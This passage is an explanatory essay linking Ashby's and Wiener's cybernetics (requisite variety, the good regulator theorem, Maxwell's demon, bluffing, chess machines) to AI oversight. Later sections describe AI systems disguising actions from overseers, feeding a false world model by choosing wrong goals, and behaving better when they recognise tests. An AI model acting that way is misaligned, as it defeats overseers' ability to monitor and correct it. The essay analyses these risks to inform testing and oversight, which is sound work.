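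| γ | k | f | a | b | c | m | d | j | h |

No response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, so no letter occurs twice in the same row. R's task is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. It can get *k* against disturbances 1, 2 and 3 by answering with γ, α and β respectively. Each row has only one *k*, so R must accept a different outcome for disturbance 4. Since there are three rows, no outcome can cover more than three disturbances. Nine disturbances therefore lead to at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes, whichever responses R chooses.

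Three is only a lower bound. In this table R can't reduce the number of outcomes below five. It can get *k* for disturbances 1 to 3, *h* for 6 and 9, and *j* for 7 and 8, but 4 and 5 each lead to a separate outcome. The law of requisite variety is the general rule that *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby summarized it as "only variety can destroy variety." The law depends on counting, not physics, so no invention can overturn it.

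He also proved the law using entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Nine equally likely disturbances have an entropy of log₂ 9, or about 3.170 bits. Let E be the outcome, H(D) the uncertainty about the disturbance, and H(D|R) the uncertainty about it that remains once the response is known. In place of the rule against repeated letters, Ashby assumed that H(E|R) is at least as large as H(D|R). In other words, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof is short:

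H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The two sides of the equals sign are two ways of writing the joint uncertainty of D and R. The next step uses the assumption, and the last holds because knowing R can never increase the average uncertainty about E. Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

The quantity in square brackets is the part of the regulator's variety that depends on the disturbance. If D fully determines R, and R uses its three responses equally often, this quantity is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. That leaves at least 1.585 bits of uncertainty in the outcome, as much as there would be with three equally likely outcomes. If R instead picks its response at random, the quantity is zero and the regulator achieves nothing, however many responses it has, because they don't depend on the disturbance.

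Both versions assume that the environment does nothing to reduce the effects of disturbances. Ashby relaxed this assumption by letting each response give the same outcome for several disturbances, which lowers the minimum. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later restatement, calls this allowance buffering and represents it with a separate term. A tortoise's shell is an example of buffering.

Shalizi's entry on Ashby calls the law a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences". Some of Ashby's own applications of it are less certain. He wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he left this claim to be tested in the future. But one order can make a million people do the same thing, and Ashby had excluded such repetition from his table.

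Ashby set his readers an exercise in which a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. Ten signallers each send him intelligence at 60 letters a minute for eight hours, with two bits to a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits. He can't fully regulate the battle, because he can learn about less than 6 per cent of what the enemy may do and answer less than 4 per cent of it, and adding signallers would not increase the number of orders he can give.

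Ashby's distinction between regulation and control connects steering control with the control of AI. Suppose a controller, C, tells a regulator, R, which outcome to aim for. If R is perfect, C gets whatever outcome it chooses, regardless of disturbances. Perfect regulation therefore gives C complete control, but only because Ashby stipulated that R must obey C. In the room with the jammed dial, the occupant has no control even though the regulator works perfectly.

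### Must a good regulator be a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant made a stronger claim about what regulation requires. They wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of the paper and notes that people still dispute what the paper proves.

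The theorem concerns a system, a regulator and the outcomes they jointly produce. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

To see why, suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Overall, A occurs 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0.97 bits. If the regulator gave the first response more often in that state, the split might become 70 to 30, and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. The original regulator was therefore not optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to a given state only if the outcome stays the same, and the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

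This result is about consistency, and it is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title. If one response gives the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always gives that response is optimal. Under the theorem, it qualifies as a model of the system even though it ignores the system. Low entropy is also an odd test of success, since a heater that holds a room at 60 degrees passes it whether or not that is the desired temperature. Conant and Ashby were more careful in the body of the paper than in the title. They admitted that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complicated. They also noted that it might seem possible to prove almost anything about models by adjusting the definition.

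The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, said that the original paper might have the "most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a work of mathematics. He pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the exact state of the system, so a device that merely copied the state to its output would count as a model of it. Giving the regulator only indirect data about the state fixes this, but the proof then shows only that the best regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state, though it might do something quite different internally.

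To show that a regulator must hold a model, Wentworth made the information arrive in two parts. The regulator receives some data, keeps only a summary, and then receives further information that determines which problem it has to solve. A navigator, for example, might take bearings at noon, write a note, throw the bearings away, and only then learn where the captain wants to go. If every possible destination lies to the north, the navigator only needs to write "north". If the captain might name any port, the navigator must record the ship's probable position and how certain it is.

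Wentworth's proof has two halves. If two sets of data support the same beliefs about the system, they call for the same actions in every later problem, so a summary that wastes no space will not distinguish them. If they support different beliefs, and some later problem has a different best action under each, then the summary must distinguish them. The summary therefore corresponds exactly to the set of probabilities that the data justify. This requires four conditions:

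- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
- it must carry information forward from one time to another;
- it keeps as little information as it can;
- the later problems are varied enough to make every difference in belief matter.

Under these conditions, "model" means roughly what people expect. But the conditions are demanding, and a neural network with plenty of spare memory and merely good performance might meet neither the first nor the third.

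Researchers have built many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can nevertheless interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Their theorem applies more widely than Conant and Ashby's, but whether an agent has a model now depends partly on the observer's interpretation, as purpose did in the 1943 definition. Taylor's objection about the brick would apply here too if such interpretations were too easy to make.

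### What a capable agent must know

A version of the question about brains now arises for AI. Some researchers build agents with an explicit world model, a component that predicts what will happen after each action. Others train agents only to act well, hoping to avoid the difficulty of modelling the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a certain class of environments, sufficiently general agents must model the world even if they are trained only to act well.

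They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and receives goals that are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. It counts as general if its chance of achieving any goal of up to *n* steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They don't need to assume anything about the agent's design or training.

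The proof works by estimating the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with an unknown probability, and that the agent will press it 20 times. With its first action, the agent must choose between two goals: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. If the true probability is 0.3, the best choice is "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 5, and "at most *k*" from 6 upwards. The switch at 6 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action produces a map of the environment without anyone looking inside the agent.

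If *P* is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With *P* at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, this is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned more accurate models. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have learned a model, since it can do its task perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

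Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated their theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The researchers consider their result less ambiguous than the good regulator theorem because they do not count a consistent policy as evidence of a model.

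*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The extended proof fails if δ reaches one half, because an agent can then toss a coin between the two goals and reveal nothing. The goals must also concern the real state of the world, because an agent can achieve goals that concern only its observations without knowing what lies behind them. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents also had to reach their goals quickly.

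The term *world model* is coming to be used as broadly as Conant and Ashby used *model*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to video generators, learned simulators and even policies that contain a model only implicitly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) supports training language models to predict their surroundings by citing Richens and colleagues' proof that general agents must have learned a world model. But the proof shows only that an agent's policy contains the information in such a model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show whether the agent uses that information to plan.

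### More actions than anyone can check

Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day and its overseers can examine 500. In Ashby's game, the actions are the disturbances and the overseers are the regulator. The overseers have two responses, "allow" and "block", which under the law can at best halve the variety of 10,000 different actions. This might seem to prove that the overseers must fail.

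The law does not prove this. If the overseers block an action, nothing happens, and that outcome is the same for every action. The row for "block" is therefore one letter repeated 10,000 times, which breaks the assumption behind the law. The overseers also don't need to reduce everything to one outcome, because Ashby's regulator only has to keep outcomes within an acceptable set. Many different actions may be acceptable, and a correct yes or no for each action would be enough.

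The overseers struggle to get the information they need to answer correctly. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, and the overseers check 500 at random and allow the rest, they will stop about five harmful actions and let about 95 through. If they hold every action until they have checked it, no harmful action gets through, but 9,500 actions are still waiting at the end of the day. They can avoid this choice between harm and delay only by getting more information, for example from a second machine that picks out suspicious actions. How much this helps depends on how accurately the machine identifies harmful actions. Extra reviewers who approve everything or block at random do not help, because their responses do not depend on the actions.

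The law also doesn't measure how hard it is to tell good actions from bad. One bit can label a computer program safe or unsafe, but an expert could need weeks to find the correct label. When a regulator responds also matters. Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that wait for an error, and noted that the second kind can never hold the outcome perfectly constant. A cow's body is an example of the first kind, because its skin senses a cold wind and it starts to make heat before its blood cools. Overseers who learn of a harmful action only through its effects have no such warning.

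Ashby's game gives the regulator (R) an important advantage because the disturbance (D) always moves first and R always sees the move. An AI system that could disguise its actions would remove this advantage, however many responses R had available.

Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could get some of the missing knowledge from the machine. An agent that understands its environment better than its supervisors do is hard to audit, but their method could extract a model of that environment from the agent's choices. The model would improve as the agent became more capable. The method is still far from practical, since even their small test environment has 2,000 possible combinations of state, action and next state, and they leave methods that scale further to future research. It also relies on the agent doing its best at whatever goal the questioner sets, so an agent that deliberately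 chose the less likely goal would give its overseers a false model.

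## Maxwell's demon and Wiener's two devils

In Ashby's game, the regulator sees every disturbance before it responds, without expending any resources to do so. Physicists had long argued about whether such observation is possible, usually using the example of Maxwell's demon, a tiny gatekeeper that James Clerk Maxwell described in his 1871 book *Theory of Heat*. Wiener treated the demon as a controller because it creates order by acting on information. He later added two devils of his own, one an obstacle that is merely hard to understand and the other an opponent who sets out to deceive.

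### A gatekeeper for molecules

Even when the air in a closed box has the same temperature throughout, its molecules move at different speeds. Suppose a wall divides the box into halves A and B, with a gate so small that molecules pass one at a time. In the version Wiener gives in *Cybernetics*, the demon opens the gate when a fast molecule approaches from A or a slow one from B, and otherwise keeps it shut. B heats up while A cools, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. The demon has created no energy, but it seems to have broken the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls.

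Wiener defined the entropy of an arrangement as the logarithm of its probability. If 100 molecules move freely between the two halves, the chance of finding all of them in half A at a given moment is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, whereas a nearly even split is common. A gas left to itself therefore drifts towards high entropy and stays there. The demon returns it to the improbable arrangements. *The Human Use of Human Beings* applies the same idea to a crowded underground station. One turnstile lets through only people who are running, and another only people moving slowly. If a passage with a treadmill connects the two, the crowd's random movement becomes a source of power.

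Wiener wrote that in nineteenth-century physics, getting information seemed to require no energy. But the demon can see a molecule only when light strikes the molecule and then the demon's eye. If the light is at the same temperature as the gas, it comes equally from every direction and the demon cannot see the molecules. If the light comes from something hotter, the demon can see for a while, but collisions between light and gas gradually bring them to the same temperature. The demon can work indefinitely only with fresh light from outside. Wiener pointed out that life on Earth has such a supply, since objects at 10 or 15 degrees Celsius receive light from a sun at many thousands of degrees.

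*Cybernetics* adds a more general argument. The second law applies to the gas and the demon together, so the entropy of the gas can fall if the entropy of the demon rises enough. The demon needs a physical connection to the gas to receive information, and through that connection it picks up the random motion of its surroundings. Eventually it falls into what Wiener, borrowing from the philosopher Leibniz, called "a certain vertigo", and can no longer tell one molecule from another.

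This may take a long time, and Wiener called a demon metastable while it is still working, meaning that its condition lasts but is not permanent. He guessed that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, might be metastable demons, and that people might be too. (The stable state of a living organism, he remarked, is to be dead.) *Enzyme as Maxwell's Demon* (2025) also treats enzymes as demons. It sets out a theory in which an enzyme that moves faster just after a reaction carries information about that reaction, and so keeps the surrounding chemicals away from equilibrium. The theory depends on enzymes speeding up in this way, which Chemistry World's *Maxwell's demon might lurk in enzyme behaviour* calls controversial.

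Wiener probably overstated the demon's role in explaining life. Heims, in his introduction to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, points to later work by the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who argued that systems far from equilibrium can form complex, orderly patterns without a demon to sort molecules.

### What the demon has to pay for

Wiener explained why the demon fails without saying how much a piece of information costs. The physicist Leo Szilard had already found a figure in 1929, by reducing the gas to a single molecule in a box. His engine works in a cycle:

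1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, trapping the molecule on one side.
2. It finds out which side the molecule is on, which is one bit of information.
3. It attaches a weight so that the molecule, by pushing the partition towards the empty side, lifts the weight.
4. The surroundings replace the energy as heat, and the demon removes the partition and starts again.

The most work the engine can do in one cycle is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2, about 0.693, appears because the molecule's space doubles. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes roughly one joule, or some 3.5 × 10²⁰ cycles. Even so, if the demon could repeat the cycle without creating entropy elsewhere, it could run a factory on the warmth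 of the air. Szilard concluded that locating the molecule must create at least as much entropy as the engine removes.

Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, physicists at IBM, attributed the demon's unavoidable use of work to erasing its memory rather than to measurement. In 1961 Landauer studied operations that send two different states of a computer to the same state, such as setting a bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value. The laws of motion keep different states different, so the lost distinction has to reappear somewhere else, usually as heat. Erasing a random bit therefore takes at least *kT* ln 2 of work. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett argues that measurement need not use up any work. If the demon's memory starts blank, copying "left" or "right" into it merges no states, and a suitable mechanism could reverse the step. Clearing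 the memory for the next cycle uses up all the work the demon has gained.

A demon with plenty of blank memory could put off erasing its records. Each cycle would then move one bit of disorder from the gas into the memory, until it was full of a random sequence of lefts and rights. The full memory resembles Wiener's vertigo, and his rule of counting the gas and the demon together still holds. But his argument about light covers only one way of measuring.

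Some philosophers of physics reject Bennett's answer. John Earman and John Norton described a demon that runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The right-hand routine ends by changing a memory that is known to read "right" back to "left". Each routine is reversible and neither erases an unknown bit, so the demon seems to escape Bennett's argument. Bennett replies that both routines then return to the same first instruction. A demon at that instruction has no record of which routine it ran, so two states have merged, and the merging must increase the entropy of the surroundings. This reply seems right. Earman and Norton also object that Landauer's principle follows from the second law, so it can't supply an independent reason to believe that the demon will fail. Bennett thinks this objection has the greatest merit, and he has less to say against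 it. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the law but defends it as a useful explanation.

The dispute continues, and the title of *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) restates the older answer. In either case, a controller must produce entropy. Real computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, so that minimum doesn't prevent anyone from supervising a machine. A more useful question for supervisors is what the information lets them do.

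### One bit of control for one bit of information

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, gave a precise answer, and compared a feedback controller to Maxwell's demon. They distinguished closed-loop control, which uses feedback, from open-loop control, which does the same thing whatever state the system is in. Their theorem is

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*

The left side is the number of bits by which a controller with feedback reduces the uncertainty about the system. Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing the system, and *I* is the information it gathers by observing. Each bit gathered can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. When Δ*H*(open) is zero, this is the inequality Ashby proved for requisite variety.

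Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty, because flipping a random switch leaves it random. If it first measures the switch's position, it can make sure that the switch ends up down, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, the sensor supplies only 0.53 bits, the switch ends up in the wrong position a tenth of the time, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. A controller that could press the switch down from either position would need no sensor.

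In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd tested the limit on a simulated system in which small differences grow at every step. They tried to hold about 10,000 trajectories close to each of four target points. At the least stable point, differences grew by a factor of about 1.73 per step, so keeping the system within an interval of width 0.01 requires measuring it to within about 0.0058. The controller never did better than the limit allows. It came close when the sensor only rounded its readings, but did clearly worse when the sensor added random noise.

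Like Conant and Ashby's, this theorem counts certainty about the outcome as success, even when the outcome is wrong. A sensor that is always wrong is likewise as useful as a perfect one, because the controller can do the opposite of what the reading suggests, but a sensor that is wrong exactly half the time is useless. An opponent who wants to keep the controller ignorant should therefore mix truth and falsehood unpredictably, whereas ordinary noise has no such aim.

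### The obstacle and the opponent

Wiener built his two devils on this difference. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he describes the scientist as playing a game against disorganisation and asks what sort of devil the scientist faces. He named the devils after two religious views of evil. Manichaeism held that good and evil were independent powers at war, while Augustine, a Christian bishop who had once been a Manichaean, thought evil was only an absence of good.

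Wiener's Manichaean devil is determined to win and will use any trick. He keeps his policy secret and changes it if we show signs of discovering it. The Augustinian devil, whom Wiener calls stupid by comparison, is the measure of our own weakness. Uncovering him may take all our resources, but he then stays uncovered. Wiener thought nature was Augustinian, and cited Einstein's remark that God is subtle but not simply mean.

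The two devils call for different habits. A physicist can repeat an experiment for years and the laws of nature will not change in response, so one success makes up for many failures. Wiener said that such work "is governed by his best moments". A chess player who makes one mistake against an alert opponent may lose the game, so the worst moments matter more. Wiener admitted that he might be biased, since he could do good science but kept ruining his chess through carelessness. He also thought that scientists were easy to dupe in war and politics because they were used to expecting an honourable enemy.

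Historians disagree a little about which devil the bomber pilot of 1942 resembles. Galison, in the interview with Najafi, treats both devils as versions of the calculating enemy that interested Wiener, though the Augustinian one cannot change the rules. Nemenyi, in *Robot Makes Free* (2023), an essay on Wiener and Leibniz, considers the pilot Manichaean because he takes evasive action to confuse the gunners. Real pilots could do that, but Wiener had not expected his predictor to cope with deliberate evasion at long range. The predictor was therefore suited to an Augustinian devil, although the army needed it for a Manichaean one.

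### How often to bluff

Bluffing is the Manichaean devil's typical trick. Following von Neumann, Wiener explained that even a failed bluff is useful, because it keeps the other side from being certain that we never bluff.

The pot holds 1 unit. Alice is equally likely to have a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only she knows which. She may bet 1 unit or decline to bet. If she bets, Bob can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by putting in 1 unit himself, after which they show their cards. If she declines to bet, the better hand takes the pot. Alice always bets her winning hands, so she only has to decide how many losing hands to bet.

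Suppose that a fraction *b* of her bets are bluffs. When Bob calls a bluff he gains 2 units, the pot and her bet, and when he calls a winning hand he loses 1. Calling and folding are equally good for him if

2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 0

which gives *b* = 1/3. Now suppose that Bob calls a fraction *c* of the time. A bluff gains Alice 1 unit if he folds and loses her 1 if he calls, so bluffing and giving up are equally good for her if

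(1 − *c*) − *c* = 0

which gives *c* = 1/2. A third of Alice's bets should therefore be bluffs, and Bob should call half the time. Since she bets all her winning hands, she has to bluff with half of the losing ones.

| Alice's policy with losing hands | Bob's best reply once he knows it | Alice's average gain per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | Always fold | 0.50 |
| Bluff with half of them | Calling and folding do equally well | 0.75 |
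| Always bluff | Always call | 0.50 |

Alice's bluffs gain her nothing on average when Bob plays well, but they help her by making him call often enough for her good hands to win more. She also doesn't need to keep the middle policy secret. Bob can't profit from knowing that she bluffs with half her losing hands, as long as he can't tell which half. Wiener's Manichaean devil, who hides his policy and changes it when an opponent discovers it, is less secure than a perfect player, who needs to hide only the cards and each random choice.

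Wiener doubted that real opponents are perfect players. Nemenyi quotes him calling von Neumann's "completely intelligent, completely ruthless" player a "perversion of the facts". He thought most games mix knaves with fools, and that a fool is about as predictable as a rat in a maze. If Bob calls only 30 per cent of the time, Alice should bluff with every losing hand, since each bluff then earns her 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units on average. But this makes her predictable too, and she loses by it as soon as Bob notices.

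### Playing against one's own creation

Unlike Alice and Bob, who meet as strangers, the builder of a machine faces something they made themselves. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener approached this case through the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God and the Devil contend for Job's soul and for mankind, respectively. In orthodox Jewish and Christian belief, God created the Devil and is the source of all his power. If God is also omnipotent and omniscient, the Devil has no chance and the contest is pointless. Wiener had already complained in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that on these terms Milton's war in heaven would be about as interesting as a professional wrestling match. He concluded that if the conflict is real, God must be less than absolutely omnipotent and might lose. He then asked more generally: "Can any creator, even a limited one, play a significant game"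 with its own creature?

Wiener answered that an omniscient being would find chess as trivial as noughts and crosses, because it would already know the best reply to every move. Human inventors lack that knowledge, so they can choose the rule by which a machine selects its moves without being able to foresee the moves.

Machines differ in how interesting they are to play against. Wiener compared playing against one to playing chess by post, where a player learns an opponent's character from the moves alone. A machine that scores moves by a fixed table is an Augustinian devil, because its character is rigid and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. If the machine adjusts its table after each game, based on what won and what lost, it may stop falling for the trick. It then resembles the Manichaean devil in one respect, though it isn't designed to bluff.

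Wiener anticipated the objection that the designer must have put all this cunning into the machine. He agreed that this is true in one sense, but replied that a designer who had foreseen all the machine's new habits could easily beat it. Yet the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel had for a time lost rather consistently to his own checkers program.

The argument shows that a creator can lose to its creature simply through its own ignorance, even if the creature has only the powers the creator gave it. But it leaves out some advantages that a creator has over a stranger. Outside the game, the builder of a machine can copy it, replay the same position many times, look inside it and switch it off.

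### Enemies that are not there

Wiener argued that scientists should not treat every obstacle as Manichaean, even if a method that works against a liar would also work against someone honest. Effort spent guarding against deceit that isn't there, or "shadow-boxing with ghosts", is lost to research. A scientist who thought like a detective would spend most of the time countering tricks that nobody was playing and trailing suspects who would willingly answer a direct question. A physicist therefore has to be naive, even deliberately so. Wiener called this trust in nature a kind of faith, because no number of observations can prove that nature will go on obeying laws.

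Wiener was writing in 1954 about more than physics. He blamed the "detective-mindedness" of scientific administrators for the barrenness of much research, though he offered only his own conviction as support. He also thought that soldiers and militant believers, whether religious or communist, make poor scientists because they learn to see an enemy behind every difficulty. In his view, belief in hidden enemies leads to witch-hunts, and he named both Lavrenti Beria, the Soviet secret police chief, and Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was then hunting communists in the United States.

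Wiener made two exceptions for living things. Patients with hysteria, he said, often produce their symptoms for an audience, often without knowing it. The other exception was germs. Just when doctors seem to have conquered one, it may mutate and send them back to where they started, as if it had planned to. This second exception blurs the line between the devils. Although germs have no intentions, treatment kills those it works on and spares the rest, so the disease changes in response to the doctor much as a Manichaean opponent would.

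### A model that recognises the test

A trained AI model resembles an Augustinian devil in that its internal settings stay the same from one test to the next once its developers have stopped training it. Testers can run it thousands of times, and unless they give it a memory, it retains nothing from earlier attempts, so they seem to have the physicist's freedom to try again. But even a fixed policy can produce different behavior in tests than in ordinary use if the model can tell the two apart.

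Models can often tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. A simple human baseline reached 92 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use.

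Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that it does. Models took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, less often when the researchers made them more aware that they were being evaluated, and more often when the researchers made them less aware.

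A made-up example shows how far this could mislead a tester. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. It will misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests, a fifth of the true rate. If it recognised every test, its record would be identical to that of a model that never misbehaves. The testers could not learn from the tests which of the two models they had, and by Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, information that a controller does not have cannot improve its control.

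None of this proves that the model is bluffing. It may behave better in tests because it has learned what people expect there, with no further plan, much as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. The germ is perhaps the closest comparison. If developers keep correcting the faults that their tests reveal, they may end up with models whose remaining faults appear only outside those tests, even if no model intended to hide anything. For a tester who has to rely on the results, that would be nearly as bad as deceit.

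Wiener's warning still applies, because testers who take every good result as a sign of cunning can learn nothing from good results. They do better to measure deception, for instance by comparing how a model behaves in tests it recognises with how it behaves in tests it mistakes for real use. They also need to know which of Wiener's habits suits the question. They can judge what a model is able to do by its best run, but they have to judge its safety by its worst. Spot checks on ordinary use also help, because the model then has no separate test to recognise. As with Alice's bluffs, the overseers could publish how often they check, as long as the model can't predict which actions they will pick.

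## Ashby's question: can a chess machine outplay its designer?

In 1952, twelve years before Wiener asked whether a creator could play a significant game against its own creature, Ashby asked much the same question about chess. In his paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, he answered yes. He was interested in whether a machine could come to judge positions better than the person who built it, rather than in whether it could win by calculating faster, which machines that already existed on paper might do.

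### The designs of 1948 to 1950

Wiener described his chess machine in a note at the end of a chapter of *Cybernetics*. It would try all its legal moves and all the legal replies for two or three moves ahead. It would assign the highest value to checkmating the opponent and the lowest to being checkmated, score captures and checks roughly as good players do, and choose its move by minimax. Wiener thought the machine would beat a careless player and lose to a careful one, and that it might be "as good a player as the vast majority of the human race".

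Shannon's 1950 plan went further, but it also gave up on perfect play, which remains out of reach even with faster computers. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that today's processors, working in parallel, are about 10⁸ times faster, which only cuts Shannon's estimate of the time needed to compute the first move from 10⁹⁰ years to about 10⁸². A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries.

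Looking just three moves ahead for each side meant scoring about a billion positions, so at a million a second the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move, most of it spent on pointless lines. Shannon contrasted this with a chess master who, when the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked him to think aloud, examined 16 lines and 44 positions in all. Shannon's improved scheme likewise followed checks, captures and threats further than quiet moves, and tried not to score a position until the exchanges in it were over. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener called this design a considerable improvement on his own. He accepted that it might play at a high amateur or even master level, but expected its style to be "stiff and rather uninteresting".

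Given enough time, the designer of a programmed chess machine could do everything it did. Alan Turing demonstrated this with a program that he and David Champernowne began in 1948. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a Ferranti computer could not run the program in 1952, so Turing played its side of a game by following the instructions on paper, taking about half an hour a move. Shannon noted that a designer who can calculate the machine's moves can in a sense play just as well, though the machine might be stronger if both had equal time. He added in a popular article, quoted in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), that a designer "sufficiently nettled" by losing could easily weaken the machine by changing its program.

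The designer set the machine's values, such as five pawns for a rook, and they would stay the same however many games it lost. Shannon called this its chief weakness. He suggested that a higher-level program might change the values according to results, but thought the methods found by then were not very practical.

### Better judgement than the designer's

Ashby asked whether a chess machine could form better judgements than its designer had put into it. He set aside wins that come from examining more positions than the opponent. Suppose two players look equally far ahead, but one values a bishop at 3 pawns and the other at 3.3. If the second player wins more often, the reason is better judgement, and Ashby's question is whether the 3.3 could have come from a source other than the designer.

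An old argument holds that it could not. If a machine contains only what its maker put there, it cannot contain a better idea of chess than the maker's. As the introduction to Ashby's papers in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* explains, the argument from design for God's existence relies on the same assumption, that nothing can show more design than its maker gave it. Ashby's answer runs as follows:

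1. The designer gives the machine the rules of chess and a random source, such as electrical noise, from which it draws rules for choosing moves.
2. The machine plays games with the rules it has drawn.
3. It keeps the rules that win and discards those that lose.
4. It draws more rules at random and repeats the process.

The designer does not have to know in advance which rules are good. The machine resembles the homeostat, except that its criterion is winning instead of stability and it keeps its successes. If its rules end up better than the designer's, the improvement came from the games. The introduction to Ashby's papers concludes that the true designer of such a machine is the human designer together with the environment that sends it information. The old argument still holds in a weaker form, since the machine is no better than its causes allow, though the designer is only one of them.

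Drawing rules at random is very different from playing moves at random. Shannon played against randomly chosen legal moves and could usually checkmate in four or five moves. He put the chance of random play winning a game against Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, at about 10⁻⁷⁵. Ashby's machine would apply a rule consistently throughout a game, so the result would be evidence about the rule.

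A lost game is often poor evidence against any one rule, since a player uses many rules in a game and any of them may have caused the loss. Ashby seems to have noticed a related difficulty. An online index to his private journal, ashby.info's *Chess*, lists a 1951 entry on how eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much". For example, a rule of giving up the queen for a pawn loses nearly every game but wins in a few positions, and a machine that discards the rule after ten losses will never find them.

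### What the noise contributes

Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, objected when Ashby presented his argument at the ninth Macy conference. They argued that noise adds no information, so a random source could not give the machine anything its designer lacked. They also argued that analysis and strategy cannot be separated, in which case Ashby could not exclude one and ask about the other.

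To assess the objection about noise, suppose that one random rule in 1,000 is better than the designer's. The chance that 3,000 draws include at least one better rule is then 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Noise can therefore produce a better rule with little effort, but nothing yet distinguishes that rule from the others.

To find a better rule, the machine needs game results. Suppose a better rule wins 55 per cent of its games against the designer's, every other rule wins 50 per cent, and no game is drawn. Over 100 games, luck alone typically moves the score by five percentage points, as much as the difference between the rules. With a test of about 600 games, a better rule would pass four times in five, and a rule only equal to the designer's would pass one time in twenty. Testing all 3,000 rules this way takes 1.8 million games, and about 150 equal rules will still pass by luck,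 alongside two or three better ones.

Measured in bits, the evidence from each game is tiny. Overcoming odds of 1,000 to one takes about 10 bits, and a game in which the better rule has a 55 per cent chance of winning supplies on average

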